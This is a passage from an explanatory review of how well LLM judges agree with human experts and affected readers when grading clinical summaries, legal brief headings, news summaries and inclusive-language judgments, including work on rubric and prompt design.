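One patient in five arrives at hospital with a record about as long as *Moby-Dick*, so hospitals have started to use language models to summarise records. Judges are often used to check these summaries and other clinical documents. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that 21 of 28 studies of judges in clinical language processing concerned documentation.

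A team from the University of Wisconsin, other universities and Epic Systems, which makes medical-record software, developed the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument (PDSQI-9) to grade such summaries. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes how they tested it. GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B summarised the records of 200 patients for a doctor about to see them for the first time. Each record covered three to five earlier visits. To get summaries of widely varying quality, the team instructed the two weaker models, and sometimes GPT-4o, to make mistakes such as inventing or omitting facts. Seven physicians then completed 779 evaluations, each taking about ten minutes.

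The table lists the nine items with Krippendorff's alpha for the physicians' agreement with one another.

| Item | What the summary should do | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Give a correct citation for each statement | 0.77 |
| Succinct | Be brief and avoid repetition | 0.66 |
| Thorough | Cover every issue that matters to the reader | 0.42 |
| Organized | Help the reader follow the patient's history | 0.40 |
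| Accurate | Contain no false information | 0.39 |
| Useful | Give relevant information in suitable detail | 0.35 |
| Synthesized | Connect the facts into a clinical picture | 0.31 |
| Comprehensible | Use clear language | 0.15 |
| Stigmatizing | Avoid language that blames or discredits the patient | Yes/no item |

The physicians agreed least on Comprehensible and Synthesized. For Comprehensible, this is partly because the summaries differed little. The median score was 5, and nobody gave a 1, even though the team had tried to make the models write incomprehensibly.

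The instrument's "Synthesized" item is harder to grade. In the instrument's example, the notes record a high blood-sugar result, a prescription for metformin and a patient who has not followed dietary advice. A good summary would connect these facts and report that the patient's diabetes is poorly controlled because the patient has difficulty following treatment. Before giving a score, each physician had to decide whether the notes needed this kind of synthesis, and the physicians all agreed on that decision for only 8.5% of 117 summaries.

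### Judges against physicians

In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested several judges on 40 of these summaries and kept the other 160 for examples and training. Each judge received the notes, the summary, the reader's specialty and the PDSQI-9 rubric. For most judges, the team used the intraclass correlation (ICC) to compare the median score from seven runs with the physicians' median.

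| Grader | ICC with physicians | Alpha with physicians | Time per summary | Cost per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, shown five graded examples | 0.818 | 0.677 | 22 seconds | $0.05 |
| Several o3-mini agents in discussion | 0.768 | 0.623 | 69 seconds | $0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.762 | 0.613 | 35 seconds | $0.02 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.733 | 0.429 | 22 seconds | No usage fee |
| GPT-4o | 0.730 | 0.574 | 12 seconds | $0.03 |
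| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.332 | 0.151 | Not reported | Not reported |
| One physician | – | – | 600 seconds | $50 |

The physician's cost assumes a rate of $300 an hour. Further training on the physicians' scores raised Llama's ICC to 0.560 but barely helped Mixtral.

Croxford and colleagues repeated the test on ProbSum, a dataset for the task of listing a patient's current medical problems from daily hospital notes. On 31 of these lists, written by models, o3-mini reached an ICC of 0.710. This was lower than its first result, even though the judge also had an expert's list of the correct diagnoses.

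### What an ICC of 0.818 means

The judge's 0.818 looks close to the physicians' own ICC of 0.867, but the two figures aren't comparable. The physicians' figure is the reliability of an average over five people, which is steadier than one person's opinion. The judge's figure treats the judge's median and the physicians' median as two graders. A standard formula converts both figures to agreement between single graders, where k is the number of graders:

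single-grader ICC = ICC ÷ (k − (k − 1) × ICC)

two physicians: 0.867 ÷ (5 − 4 × 0.867) = 0.57

judge and median physician: 0.818 ÷ (2 − 0.818) = 0.69

The judge's figure is higher because the median of several physicians' scores is less noisy than one physician's score. By the same theory, one physician would reach about 0.7 against the average of several colleagues, so o3-mini did about as well as another physician would have. When Croxford and colleagues replaced a physician with the judge, the group's ICC did not change significantly.

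The judge would probably agree with physicians less in ordinary hospital use. The deliberate mistakes made the summaries vary unusually widely in quality, which raises the ICC. A hospital that uses one good summariser will have summaries much closer in quality, which are harder to tell apart.

The figure also appears to combine scores for different items, since its margin of error is about what 300 separate scores would give. Combining them makes agreement easier. The physicians' median score was 5 for Comprehensible and 3 for Useful, so a judge could partly agree with them by giving every summary those scores without reading it.

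Leniency also doesn't affect this form of ICC. GPT-4o and Mixtral have almost the same ICC, but Mixtral's alpha is much lower because it typically scored summaries a point higher than the physicians did. The best judge was also lenient, usually matching the physicians' scores or exceeding them by one point. This matters if a hospital sets a minimum score for using a summary.

Croxford and colleagues don't report an ICC for each item, so it is unclear whether the judges also did worst on Comprehensible and Synthesized. GPT-4o fell furthest behind o3-mini on Cited, Organized and Synthesized. It gave one summary a 5 for Synthesized and praised its "excellent synthesis", while o3-mini and the median physician gave it a 2 because the summary only loosely grouped the facts.

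Later results suggest that a hospital should test an LLM judge on each criterion separately. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five LLM judges with clinicians on eleven criteria, in which even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some criteria. It also cites a study in which more than 400 physicians rated real cases, and their ratings differed substantially from those of AI evaluators.

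### BriefMe: an expert rates the ratings

A legal brief is a written argument that a lawyer submits to a court. *BRIEFME* (Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built from briefs to the US Supreme Court. In one task, a model reads a section of a brief and writes a one-sentence heading that summarises the section's argument. One real heading, from a brief about asking jurors what they have read about a case, is "Content questioning is particularly important in the modern media landscape." In a second task, the model fills in a heading missing from the table of contents.

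The judge, o3-mini, rated each heading from 1 ("Ineffective") to 5 ("Exemplary Legal Argument") and justified its rating. Woo and colleagues based its instructions on guides to legal writing. They planned to compare its ratings with those of human experts, but the experts seldom agreed with one another. Some of the experts' justifications were generic or irrelevant, and the team suspected that some had used AI tools.

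One author with legal expertise therefore read the scores and justifications from the LLM judge and the human experts, and marked each from 1 (unfair) to 5 (fully fair). To hide who had written what, the team shuffled the ratings and paraphrased the justifications.

| Task | Judge's average | Range of human experts' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a section's heading | 4.6 | 2.4 to 4.2 |
| Filling in a missing heading | 4.9 | 3.1 to 4.3 |

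Woo and colleagues conclude that the judge is more reliable than the human graders. The author found its ratings more reasonable, but that doesn't show they were more accurate. A specific, well-argued justification could make either a 3 or a 4 seem fair for the same heading. Paraphrasing hides the writing style but keeps the argument, which could have persuaded the author, as the judge's explanations persuaded some practitioners in the EvalAssist study.

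The author also belonged to the team that wrote the judge's instructions, so probably shared its idea of a good heading. The human graders were a weak comparison for the judge if some of them were careless or used AI. Some may also have given sound scores but justified them poorly, which would have lowered their own marks.

Other evidence suggests that the judge can separate good headings from bad ones but is less precise near the top of the scale. It gave sentences picked at random from the section an average score of only 2.1. An author reviewed 105 headings by the three best models and found those rated 4 or 5 clearly better than those rated 3 or below, but could not reliably tell a 4 from a 5.

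This limits what the benchmark can show about models and lawyers. Woo and colleagues removed the lawyers' headings that the judge had rated 3 or lower, about 43% of the total. The remaining headings averaged 4.0, compared with 4.3 for GPT-4o's. Much of that difference probably depends on the distinction between a 4 and a 5. The gap was larger on 168 newer briefs, where GPT-4o averaged 4.3 and the lawyers 3.5. But the judge often marked lawyers down for unpersuasive phrasing, and an experienced advocate may have reason to choose a plain heading that a writing guide would discourage.

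A better test would have the expert grade the headings before seeing anyone else's ratings. The team could also attach convincing justifications to deliberately wrong scores. If the expert still called those scores fair, the 4.6 would mostly reflect how persuasive the justifications were.

### Editorial criteria for Italian news

Donati, Savino and Torroni reported much lower agreement in *Do Large Language Models understand how to be judges?*, a paper from LUHME, a 2025 workshop on language understanding. They worked with the Italian publisher Zanichelli to write detailed rubrics for coherence, consistency, fluency, relevance and ordering (whether a summary presents its points in the same sequence as the article).

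GPT-4o wrote 50 summaries of ten recent Italian news articles, each with a planned level of quality on one criterion. For a summary with low coherence, for example, GPT-4o was prompted to shuffle the content but keep the facts correct. People checked and edited the results, and one expert scored every summary from 1 to 5 on all five criteria. Twenty-four models then scored the summaries in the same way.

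The best judge, o4-mini, had a Spearman correlation of only 0.28 with the expert across the 250 scores. GPT-4o reached 0.06, and for 18 of the 24 models the correlation was not significantly different from zero. The models' average errors ranged from 1.04 to 1.84 points. Only three models had an average error below 1.2 points, which is what a program that always answered 3 would get if the expert's scores were spread evenly from 1 to 5.

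The paper's abstract reports correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 for criteria such as relevance, but the published results include no breakdown by criterion to support this. Correlations that high do appear between models. GPT-4.1 had a correlation of 0.81 with GPT-4o, for example, but only 0.10 with the expert.

The judges may share a bias, or the expert may have graded unusually. With only one expert, it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone. But the team knew how good each summary was meant to be on one criterion, so comparing the expert's and the judges' scores with the intended levels could help settle the question.

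Donati and colleagues distinguish checkable questions, such as whether a summary includes every key claim, from subjective ones, such as whether its tone is appropriate. Tone was not among their five criteria, so their results don't measure how well judges assess it. The judges scored more generously than the expert, especially on fluency and coherence, which are among the more subjective criteria. The example summaries in the prompt may have contributed, since most came from SummEval, whose worst summaries are garbled. An awkward sentence by GPT-4o might seem fluent next to those.

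The physicians' PDSQI-9 scores allow a better comparison, though only between people. The physicians agreed well on citations, which are easy to check, and poorly on synthesis, which requires clinical judgement. But they agreed no better on accuracy than on organization. Most accuracy scores were high, which lowers alpha, and a physician has to find an error in about 3,000 words of notes before scoring it. Raters can therefore disagree even on a criterion that has a correct answer.

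The PDSQI-9 item closest to measuring tone covers stigmatizing language, such as writing that a patient "claims" to be in pain. The physicians who graded a summary all gave the same answer on this item 87% of the time, though high agreement is likely if few summaries contain such language.

### Omissions that matter to a physician

Specialists can notice when a summary leaves out something its reader needs to act on. In an example from the PDSQI-9 instructions, a consultant recommends that a patient's family doctor order a DEXA scan, which measures bone density. If the summary for the family doctor omits the recommendation, the patient may never have the scan. The omission matters much less if the consultant has already ordered the scan. A general reader, or a judge that only checked each sentence against the notes, would probably find nothing wrong with the summary in either case.

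Omissions are common in clinical summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians examined 147 AI summaries of patient records and found 46 omissions but only five hallucinations.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether judges notice missing facts. They checked notes of medical consultations against the transcripts, then removed one fact from some copies and added or changed one in others. Eight versions of a judge, all using the same GPT model, graded the original and altered notes. When a fact had been added or changed, the judges ranked the original higher in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When a fact was missing, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

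In real use, a judge has no complete version of the note for comparison. Without one, the best of the eight judges flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, so its warnings were almost useless. Asking whether anything important was missing helped only slightly. Fox and colleagues explain that omissions are harder to catch than false statements because they leave no text to check. When the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, it found 37% of the omissions and raised false alarms on 6% of the complete notes.

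The eight judges ran with reasoning off, but the fact-listing judge could reason, which probably explains part of its success. With reasoning off, a judge given the same prompt ranked the complete note higher in only 55% of pairs where the other note was missing a fact. Reasoning alone may not be enough, since a Gemini model that could reason was still much worse at catching omissions than false statements. One version of it did catch about a fifth of omissions with few false alarms. The lead researcher works at Composo, which runs its own judge for checking faithfulness, but that judge also did poorly on omissions.

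This is compatible with the high ICC in the Wisconsin study. Many of those summaries came from models told to make several kinds of mistake, so a judge could recognise a bad summary without noticing each missing fact. Fox and colleagues removed one fact from an otherwise good note, which is closer to the DEXA case.

Other evidence is mixed. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared LLM judges with clinicians on whether medical chatbots' answers were complete, and Fox and colleagues report that the judges did little better than chance. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), judges and clinicians agreed on omissions in 26 of 30 assessments of AI-written case reports, though few of those reports may have omitted anything important.

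Physicians also miss omissions. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions in AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught false statements at about the same rate, so unlike the LLM judges, they were not worse at catching omissions.

To find important omissions, a judge must also identify which facts matter. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in the notes a clinician would include in a summary. An LLM judge then checked whether an AI summary covered the 100 highest-ranked sentences. A second system used GPT-5-mini to pick the important sentences instead. Each system proposed up to ten omissions per summary for 25 hospital stays, and two physicians reviewed them without knowing which system had proposed each one. On average, at least one physician confirmed 5.6 omissions per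 summary from the system with the trained model and 3.3 from the other.

The trained model learns from what clinicians wrote, so it may learn to ignore what they tend to leave out. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written consultation notes against their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Missing facts were the most common kind. If hospital doctors often leave recommended DEXA scans out of their summaries, a model trained on those summaries will probably treat the scans as unimportant.

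## Exclusionary language: model verdicts against disabled readers and language annotators

Few published studies test LLM judges on whether emails are inclusive. Two related studies measure other things. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), people and models read Japanese emails, such as requests for a deadline extension, and rated their impressions of the writers. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), LLM judges chose the workplace email that better achieved its purpose, and Gemini 3 Flash rated the emails for empathy, formality and tact.

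The closest evidence on inclusivity comes from other kinds of text. Three studies compare models' judgments with those of disabled people on ableist language, which demeans or excludes people because of a disability. Several others test models on gendered wording or discouraged terms, usually against reference labels that follow a written rule. People agree with one another much more when they apply a written rule, but the models' agreement with people improves less reliably.

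### Ratings of 200 social media comments

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 175 ableist comments and 25 harmless ones, mostly from Twitter and Reddit. They found many of the ableist comments by searching for posts that disabled people had called out as offensive. These comments usually come from strangers and target disabled people, unlike workplace emails. The team classed 62 of the 175 as openly hateful. The other 113 are more relevant to emails because their prejudice is implicit, as in a patronising compliment.

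Four models rated every comment from 1 to 10 for toxicity and for ableism, and the team averaged the ratings over 20 runs. A group of 130 disabled people and 60 non-disabled people rated up to ten comments each on the same scales. The table gives the average ratings.

| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of harmless comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
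| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

All four models rated ableist comments as less toxic than disabled people did, although Llama's gap was not statistically significant. Only Gemini also rated the comments as less ableist than disabled people did. Claude rated their ableism more than a point higher than disabled people did.

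The models could therefore rate a comment as ableist but only mildly toxic. Disabled people made little distinction between ableism and toxicity, and their ratings for the two correlated at 0.825. The instructions may explain part of this difference, because participants received a definition of toxicity that covered comments likely to make people leave a discussion, while the models received no definition.

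The models' toxicity ratings were close to disabled people's for openly hateful comments but lower for implicit ones. Disabled people rated "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.67 on average, while GPT-4 rated it 3.80. They rated "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see" 8.40, while Gemini rated it 2.60. A judge with this weakness would probably miss the kind of remark a well-meaning colleague might put in an email.

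Models also overestimated ableism. One comment explained that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur and still affects them. Claude rated the comment's ableism at 6.6, while disabled people rated it at 1.33. A filter that relied on Claude's score could block an employee's complaint about the word.

Gemini gave the lowest toxicity ratings, but its ratings correlated most strongly with disabled people's (0.51, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4). A developer could partly correct for Gemini's low ratings by lowering the threshold for flagging a comment, but changing the threshold would not bring GPT-4's ranking of comments closer to disabled people's.

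### The same comments in the United States and India

In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) gave 100 of these comments to newer models, four from the United States and four from India. They compared the models' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, with those of 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India. The table shows the average ableism ratings for the English versions.

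| Rater | Ableist comments | Harmless comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people in India | 6.97 | 2.43 |
| Disabled people in the US | 6.47 | 1.12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (US) | 9.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o (US) | 8.98 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (US) | 8.32 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (US) | 7.61 | 0.70 |
| Nanda (India) | 7.04 | 2.29 |
| Gajendra (India) | 6.98 | 3.91 |
| Krutrim 2 (India) | 6.37 | 0.13 |
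| Airavata (India) | 4.01 | 1.18 |

All four US models rated the ableist comments as more ableist than either group of disabled people did. They also rated them as more toxic than the American participants did, which reverses the main finding of the earlier study. Gemini gave the lowest ableism ratings in the earlier study and the highest in this one. The scale and the selection of comments changed slightly, but too little to explain a jump of almost four points. A developer who corrects for one version's leniency may therefore make the next version far too strict.

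Phutane and Vashistha conclude that US models overrate harm and Indian models underrate it, compared with disabled people in India. But the US models also rated harmless comments lower than Indian participants did, so they were using more of the scale rather than rating everything too high. Gajendra's average rating for ableist comments almost exactly matched that of Indian participants, but its average for harmless comments was also fairly high, so the two averages differed by only 3.1 points, compared with 4.5 for the participants.

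The two groups of disabled people often disagreed, sharply on some comments. The correlation between their ableism ratings was 0.55.

| Comment | Disabled people in India | Disabled people in the US |
|---|---|---|
| "All people with disabilities are defective" | 9.56 | 9.11 |
| "It's amazing how positive you are!" | 1.63 | 5.28 |
| "But you're so young to be on all this medication!" | 3.30 | 7.04 |
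| "Are you sure your partner loves you?" | 8.13 | 0.67 |

Indian participants generally took the remarks about positivity and medication as well-intentioned, while American participants found them patronising or dismissive. American participants considered the question about a partner rude to anyone, disabled or not. Indian participants connected it with the fear that a partner stays only out of pity.

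The US models rated the medication remark 6.75 on average, close to the American participants' rating. An employer that used one of them to check emails to staff in both countries might therefore apply a largely American standard. Telling the models that the disabled person was in India did not significantly change the ratings from seven of the eight.

Across all the comments, US models were also more lenient in Hindi than in English, while Indian participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the languages. For example, the US models gave "What is wrong with you?" an average toxicity of 8.32 in English but 3.17 in Hindi, though part of that drop may come from the translation. A judge that performs well on English emails may miss the same insult in another language.

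### Explanations and corrections

Phutane and colleagues also asked 40 disabled people to review the models' explanations. Many found them generic, clinical or judgemental. In response to a claim that blind people can't have light-sensitive migraines, Claude referred to a "fundamental misunderstanding of disability", while a disabled participant pointed out that many blind people have some sight. Gemini called a prayer for God to take away someone's wheelchair "extremely malicious", but a participant thought the speaker probably didn't understand why people need one. Participants wanted explanations that would teach the writer something.

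A model can also flag a comment for the wrong reason. Phutane and Vashistha report that Krutrim flagged "Are you sure you're not just doing this for attention?" as implying that disabled people can't feel genuine emotions. The comment actually accuses someone of faking a disability. A reader who saw only a score of 8, without the explanation, would think the model had judged the comment correctly.

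A later study found more enthusiasm for a model's explanations. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, had GPT-4o write seven short stories, each about a character with a different disability, and recruited 110 people with those disabilities. Each participant marked ableist phrases in one story, explained the problem and rewrote the sentence. The team combined these responses into one human annotation per story, and GPT-4o annotated the same stories separately.

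Another 106 disabled people reviewed both annotations, believing that AI had produced both. They agreed with an average of 72.3% of the identifications, explanations and corrections in each. Overall, 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's annotations, 23.4% preferred the human ones and 32.7% had no preference. Reviewers praised GPT-4o's clarity and consistency, but some found its tone sterile or its edits excessive. One objected that it had removed a character's deafness from the story. The human annotations had more emotional depth, but their corrections didn't always match their explanations.

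Such mismatches are likely when researchers merge the work of several people. GPT-4o had also drafted summaries of the human explanations and corrections, and the team then edited those drafts. The result therefore doesn't show that readers would prefer GPT-4o to one careful disabled editor.

The study also can't show how much ableism GPT-4o missed, because reviewers rated only phrases flagged in an annotation. They also read the explanations before deciding whether they agreed. One participant at first saw nothing ableist in a story but came to accept some of GPT-4o's points. This could be learning or persuasion, as with the practitioners who changed their answers while using EvalAssist.

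### Gendered wording and discouraged terms

Job advertisements are closer to workplace emails, since both address a mixed group of readers in a professional tone. *Artificial Conversations, Real Results* (Mohammadi, Romano and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Italian advertisements using a grammatical rule that counts a sentence as non-inclusive if it refers to the candidate only in the masculine or only in the feminine. "Infermiere" (a male nurse) fails, while "insegnante" (a teacher of either gender) passes.

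The team built most of its test sentences by inserting words of known gender into templates, so the labels followed automatically. GPT-4o-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 88.8% on these sentences, but only 64.7% on real advertisements that people had labelled by hand. A small Phi-3 model that the team trained on template sentences fell from 99.1% to 70.2%. Five other small models scored between 51% and 55% on the real advertisements, barely above chance.

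The published rates imply that the test set of real advertisements had 94 items, 43 of them non-inclusive. GPT-4o-mini caught 32 of those but wrongly rejected 23 of the 51 inclusive ones. Phi-3 got seven more items right overall, so its lead could be chance. The drop in performance from templates to real advertisements was much larger, which suggests that a model can learn to recognise standard examples of a rule without being able to apply it to ordinary writing.

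Models also did poorly on terms from an existing list. *An Evaluation of LLMs for Detecting Harmful Computing Terms* tested whether models could identify harmful or non-inclusive language using 64 terms from a curated database. Gemini Flash 2.0 found 44 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 37. GPT-4 found 35 at first, then 28 and 24 when given the prompt again. The test included no harmless terms, so a model that flagged every term would have scored 64 out of 64.

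The prompt also did not define harm for the models. The database contains "master/slave" and "blacklist", but also "average user" and "sanity check". A model that accepts "average user" may apply a narrower definition of harm than the people who compiled the list. If a company wants to enforce a fixed list, a word search will find every term on it. A language model is useful for deciding whether the context makes a term acceptable, but this test did not measure that.

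### A judge of gender-inclusive translations

Polish often uses masculine nouns for groups that include women. Wróblewska and Żuk (2025), in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, wrote guidelines for avoiding this. A writer can name both genders, as in "pacjenci i pacjentki" (male and female patients), or use a neutral expression.

One human evaluator and a judge, Qwen3-30B, scored 114 English-to-Polish translations of legal texts on a scale of 1 to 5. The judge compared each translation with a reference version that followed the guidelines. Their inclusivity scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.54, lower than for completeness (0.77) but much higher than for linguistic correctness (0.14). The judge also gave lower inclusivity scores, averaging 3.1 against the evaluator's 3.9.

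A correlation of 0.54 seems low for a judge with written rules and a model answer. One likely reason is that the rules apply to single words, while the score covers a whole passage. The evaluator counted 512 words in the translations that needed an inclusive form, and 282 of them had a correct one. The judge's prompt doesn't specify whether a translation that gets about half of such words right deserves a 2, a 3 or a 4.

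Models can also recognise when gender-neutral wording is appropriate without consistently producing it. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) found this in five open-weight models translating English sentences into Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. The prompt called for neutral wording when the English source left a person's gender open, and gendered wording when it specified the gender. The study tested the models as translators, not as judges of other models' text.

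Written rules for inclusive language can contradict one another. The Polish guidelines recommend naming both genders, as in the equivalent of "male and female patients", while the translation prompt that Savoldi and colleagues used forbids such pairs. The Polish guidelines also omit non-binary forms, which Wróblewska and Żuk consider not yet standardised, though they acknowledge that the omission falls short of full inclusivity.

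### A compliment that passes a word list

Take an invented sentence from an email to all staff:

> Thanks to Priya for a superb presentation. You would never know she is blind!

A list of discouraged terms might contain "wheelchair-bound", "suffers from" and "blind spot". This email contains none of them, so it passes, and any two people who apply the list will agree. Adding "blind" to the list would flag the email, but it would also flag "Blind colleagues can request the slides in Braille", which is helpful and accurate.

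The compliment implies that a good presentation by a blind person is surprising, and it praises Priya for seeming sighted. A blind colleague who reads it learns that others expect less of blind staff. "Thanks to Priya for a superb presentation" expresses the same gratitude without the insult.

A more detailed rubric could include an instruction to flag praise that treats a disabled person's competence as surprising, which would probably catch this email. But someone has to recognise the harm before writing that instruction, and a grader must still decide whether the praise expresses surprise. Smith and colleagues found a similar case in a story about a blind character, Emily, who felt "a sense of accomplishment" as she smelled freshly brewed coffee. A third of participants considered the sentence ableist.

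### Does a written rule make agreement easier?

Two annotators following Wróblewska and Żuk's guidelines agreed more closely than the disabled participants who looked for ableism in Smith and colleagues' stories. The annotators rewrote Polish texts containing about 2.1 million tokens. One changed 41,575 tokens and the other changed 40,239, with 36,049 in common, which implies a kappa of about 0.88 on which tokens needed changing. The disabled participants' kappas ranged from 0.18 to 0.40, depending on the story.

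The comparison is imperfect because the Polish annotators followed detailed guidelines over a large collection, while the story readers completed a short survey. Training may explain part of the gap. People following the same rule can also reach different solutions. When Savoldi and colleagues gave three professional translators the same sentences to make neutral, their versions matched only 9% to 15% of the time, depending on the language.

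The models show a less clear pattern.

| Task | Basis of the human verdicts | Model's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Italian job advertisements | Grammatical gender | 65% balanced accuracy (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Inclusive Polish translation | Written guidelines | Correlation of 0.54 (Qwen3-30B) |
| Toxicity of ableist comments | Disabled people's reactions | Correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 (four models) |

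Only the two correlations are directly comparable, and the Polish judge, which had written rules, did barely better than Gemini did at predicting disabled people's reactions. A written rule seems to help a model most when the verdict follows directly from it, as on the Italian template sentences, where GPT-4o-mini did far better than on real advertisements. None of these studies tested a leading model of late 2026. Such a model might apply the Italian or Polish rules much better, but someone would still have to decide which rule it should apply.

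High agreement on a rule also doesn't make the rule a good measure of inclusivity. Everyone can agree that the email about Priya contains no listed term, but that doesn't show the email is inclusive.

### Whose rating should count?

The main argument for relying on affected readers is that they experience the harm and can notice what others miss. In the study of 200 comments, non-disabled people rated ableist comments about a point lower than disabled people did. A general panel would mostly reproduce the lower rating. Phutane and colleagues cite an estimate that about one person in six has a significant disability. If a panel has the same proportion, its average ableism rating will be:

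general panel = (1/6 × 7.15) + (5/6 × 6.19) = 6.35

That is much closer to the non-disabled average than to the disabled average. A judge tuned to match this panel would learn to treat disabled people's reactions as minor deviations.

There are also reasons to use a general panel. An email to all staff reaches many kinds of reader, and wording that suits one group may confuse or exclude another. Smith and colleagues warn that expecting disabled people to keep correcting others' language gives them an unfair share of the work. Some disabled participants in their study also disliked enforcing a single acceptable vocabulary. One said disabled people are "a lot more resilient than you're giving us credit for".

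Disabled and non-disabled people gave the 25 harmless comments almost the same average rating for ableism (2.23 and 2.25), so there is no sign that disabled readers object to harmless remarks more than others do. On this evidence, disabled readers should set the standard for whether a text demeans disabled people. A general panel can still help with other questions, such as whether the message is clear.

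A blind person has no special authority on autism, so Smith and colleagues matched readers to stories about their own disability. Even people with the same disability disagree, so someone must decide how many objections are enough to flag a sentence. For their human annotations, Smith and colleagues kept any phrase that at least two of the 15 to 18 readers had flagged for a similar reason. An objection from a third of readers, as in the case of Emily's coffee, would be enough under that rule but not under a majority rule.

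An average can hide this kind of split. An email averages 5 out of 10 if ten readers all rate it 5, but also if five rate it 1 and five rate it 9, and in the second case it has seriously offended five people. Anyone who tests a judge on inclusivity should therefore publish the spread of ratings for each group and set the threshold before seeing the judge's verdicts.

The groups need separate results, as SummEval's two panels do. Averaging the Indian and American ratings of "It's amazing how positive you are!" gives about 3.5. A judge that returned 3.5 would match that average but rate the remark too harshly for most of the Indian readers and too leniently for most of the Americans.

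## Whether better rubrics, prompts, models and juries raise agreement

To make LLM judges agree more with people, researchers have tried writing longer rubrics, tuning prompts on hand-labelled cases, switching models, showing the judge more material, and combining several judges into a jury. Showing the judge the source document makes a large difference to faithfulness checks, while a longer rubric usually makes a small one. Tuned prompts and trained juries can do well on texts like those used to develop them but lose their advantage on different ones.

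### Longer rubrics

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more detailed rubrics raise agreement with human ratings, using models from 2023 and 2024. The models scored eight collections of human-rated texts, including summaries, stories and worked solutions to reasoning problems. One prompt asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5. A second added the name of a criterion, such as "Logicality". The third gave the full rubric, with a definition of the criterion and a description of each score. The table shows the average Pearson correlation with the human ratings.

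| Judge | Generic prompt | Criterion's name | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |

Naming the criterion helped all four judges. The full rubric then added almost nothing for GPT-4 Turbo and made Phi-3 worse, although it helped the small Llama model. On SummEval's news summaries, average agreement across models rose only from 0.345 with the generic prompt to 0.376 with the full rubric. On one collection of stories, it rose from 0.193 to 0.340.

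Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that models already grade qualities such as fluency much as people do, and need instructions mainly for unusual criteria. So a definition probably matters more for inclusivity than for fluency, since the EvalAssist practitioners gave the word "inclusivity" four different meanings.

The team also scored texts without any prompt, using perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a model's predictions. On SummEval, perplexity correlated with the human ratings at 0.408, more strongly than the scores from any of the three prompts. This is probably because SummEval contains garbled summaries, which are very improbable. A judge may therefore do well on SummEval without following its rubric.

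*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) ran a newer comparison with ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The judges rated the toxicity and sentiment of sentences and checked answers to very difficult questions against the correct answers, but they did not grade summaries. On toxicity, replacing a minimal prompt with a long one that included examples raised the judges' agreement with people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.910 to 0.941. On sentiment, alpha stayed at about 0.96.

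When the judges checked answers, longer prompts hardly changed their accuracy but made them much stricter. The published rates imply these counts for 12,000 verdicts with each prompt:

| Prompt | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 330 | 76 | 96.6% |
| Long, with examples | 249 | 226 | 96.0% |

The long prompt tripled the number of correct answers that the judges rejected. A developer who tracked only accuracy would miss this.

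The accuracy figures were calculated in a way that favours the judges. At least 90% of the judge designs agreed on 553 of the 600 answers. For these, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth, so a mistake that nearly all the judges made would count as correct. On the other 47 answers, which people resolved by hand, the judges were right only 64% of the time.

The choice of scale can matter more than the length of the prompt. On a scale from −3 to 3, the judges overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points (converted to a seven-point scale), probably because zero suggests "neutral" rather than "moderately toxic". Changing only the scale moved one judge's average by 0.93 points. Prompts that explained each score reduced the problem.

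### Tuning a prompt on labelled cases

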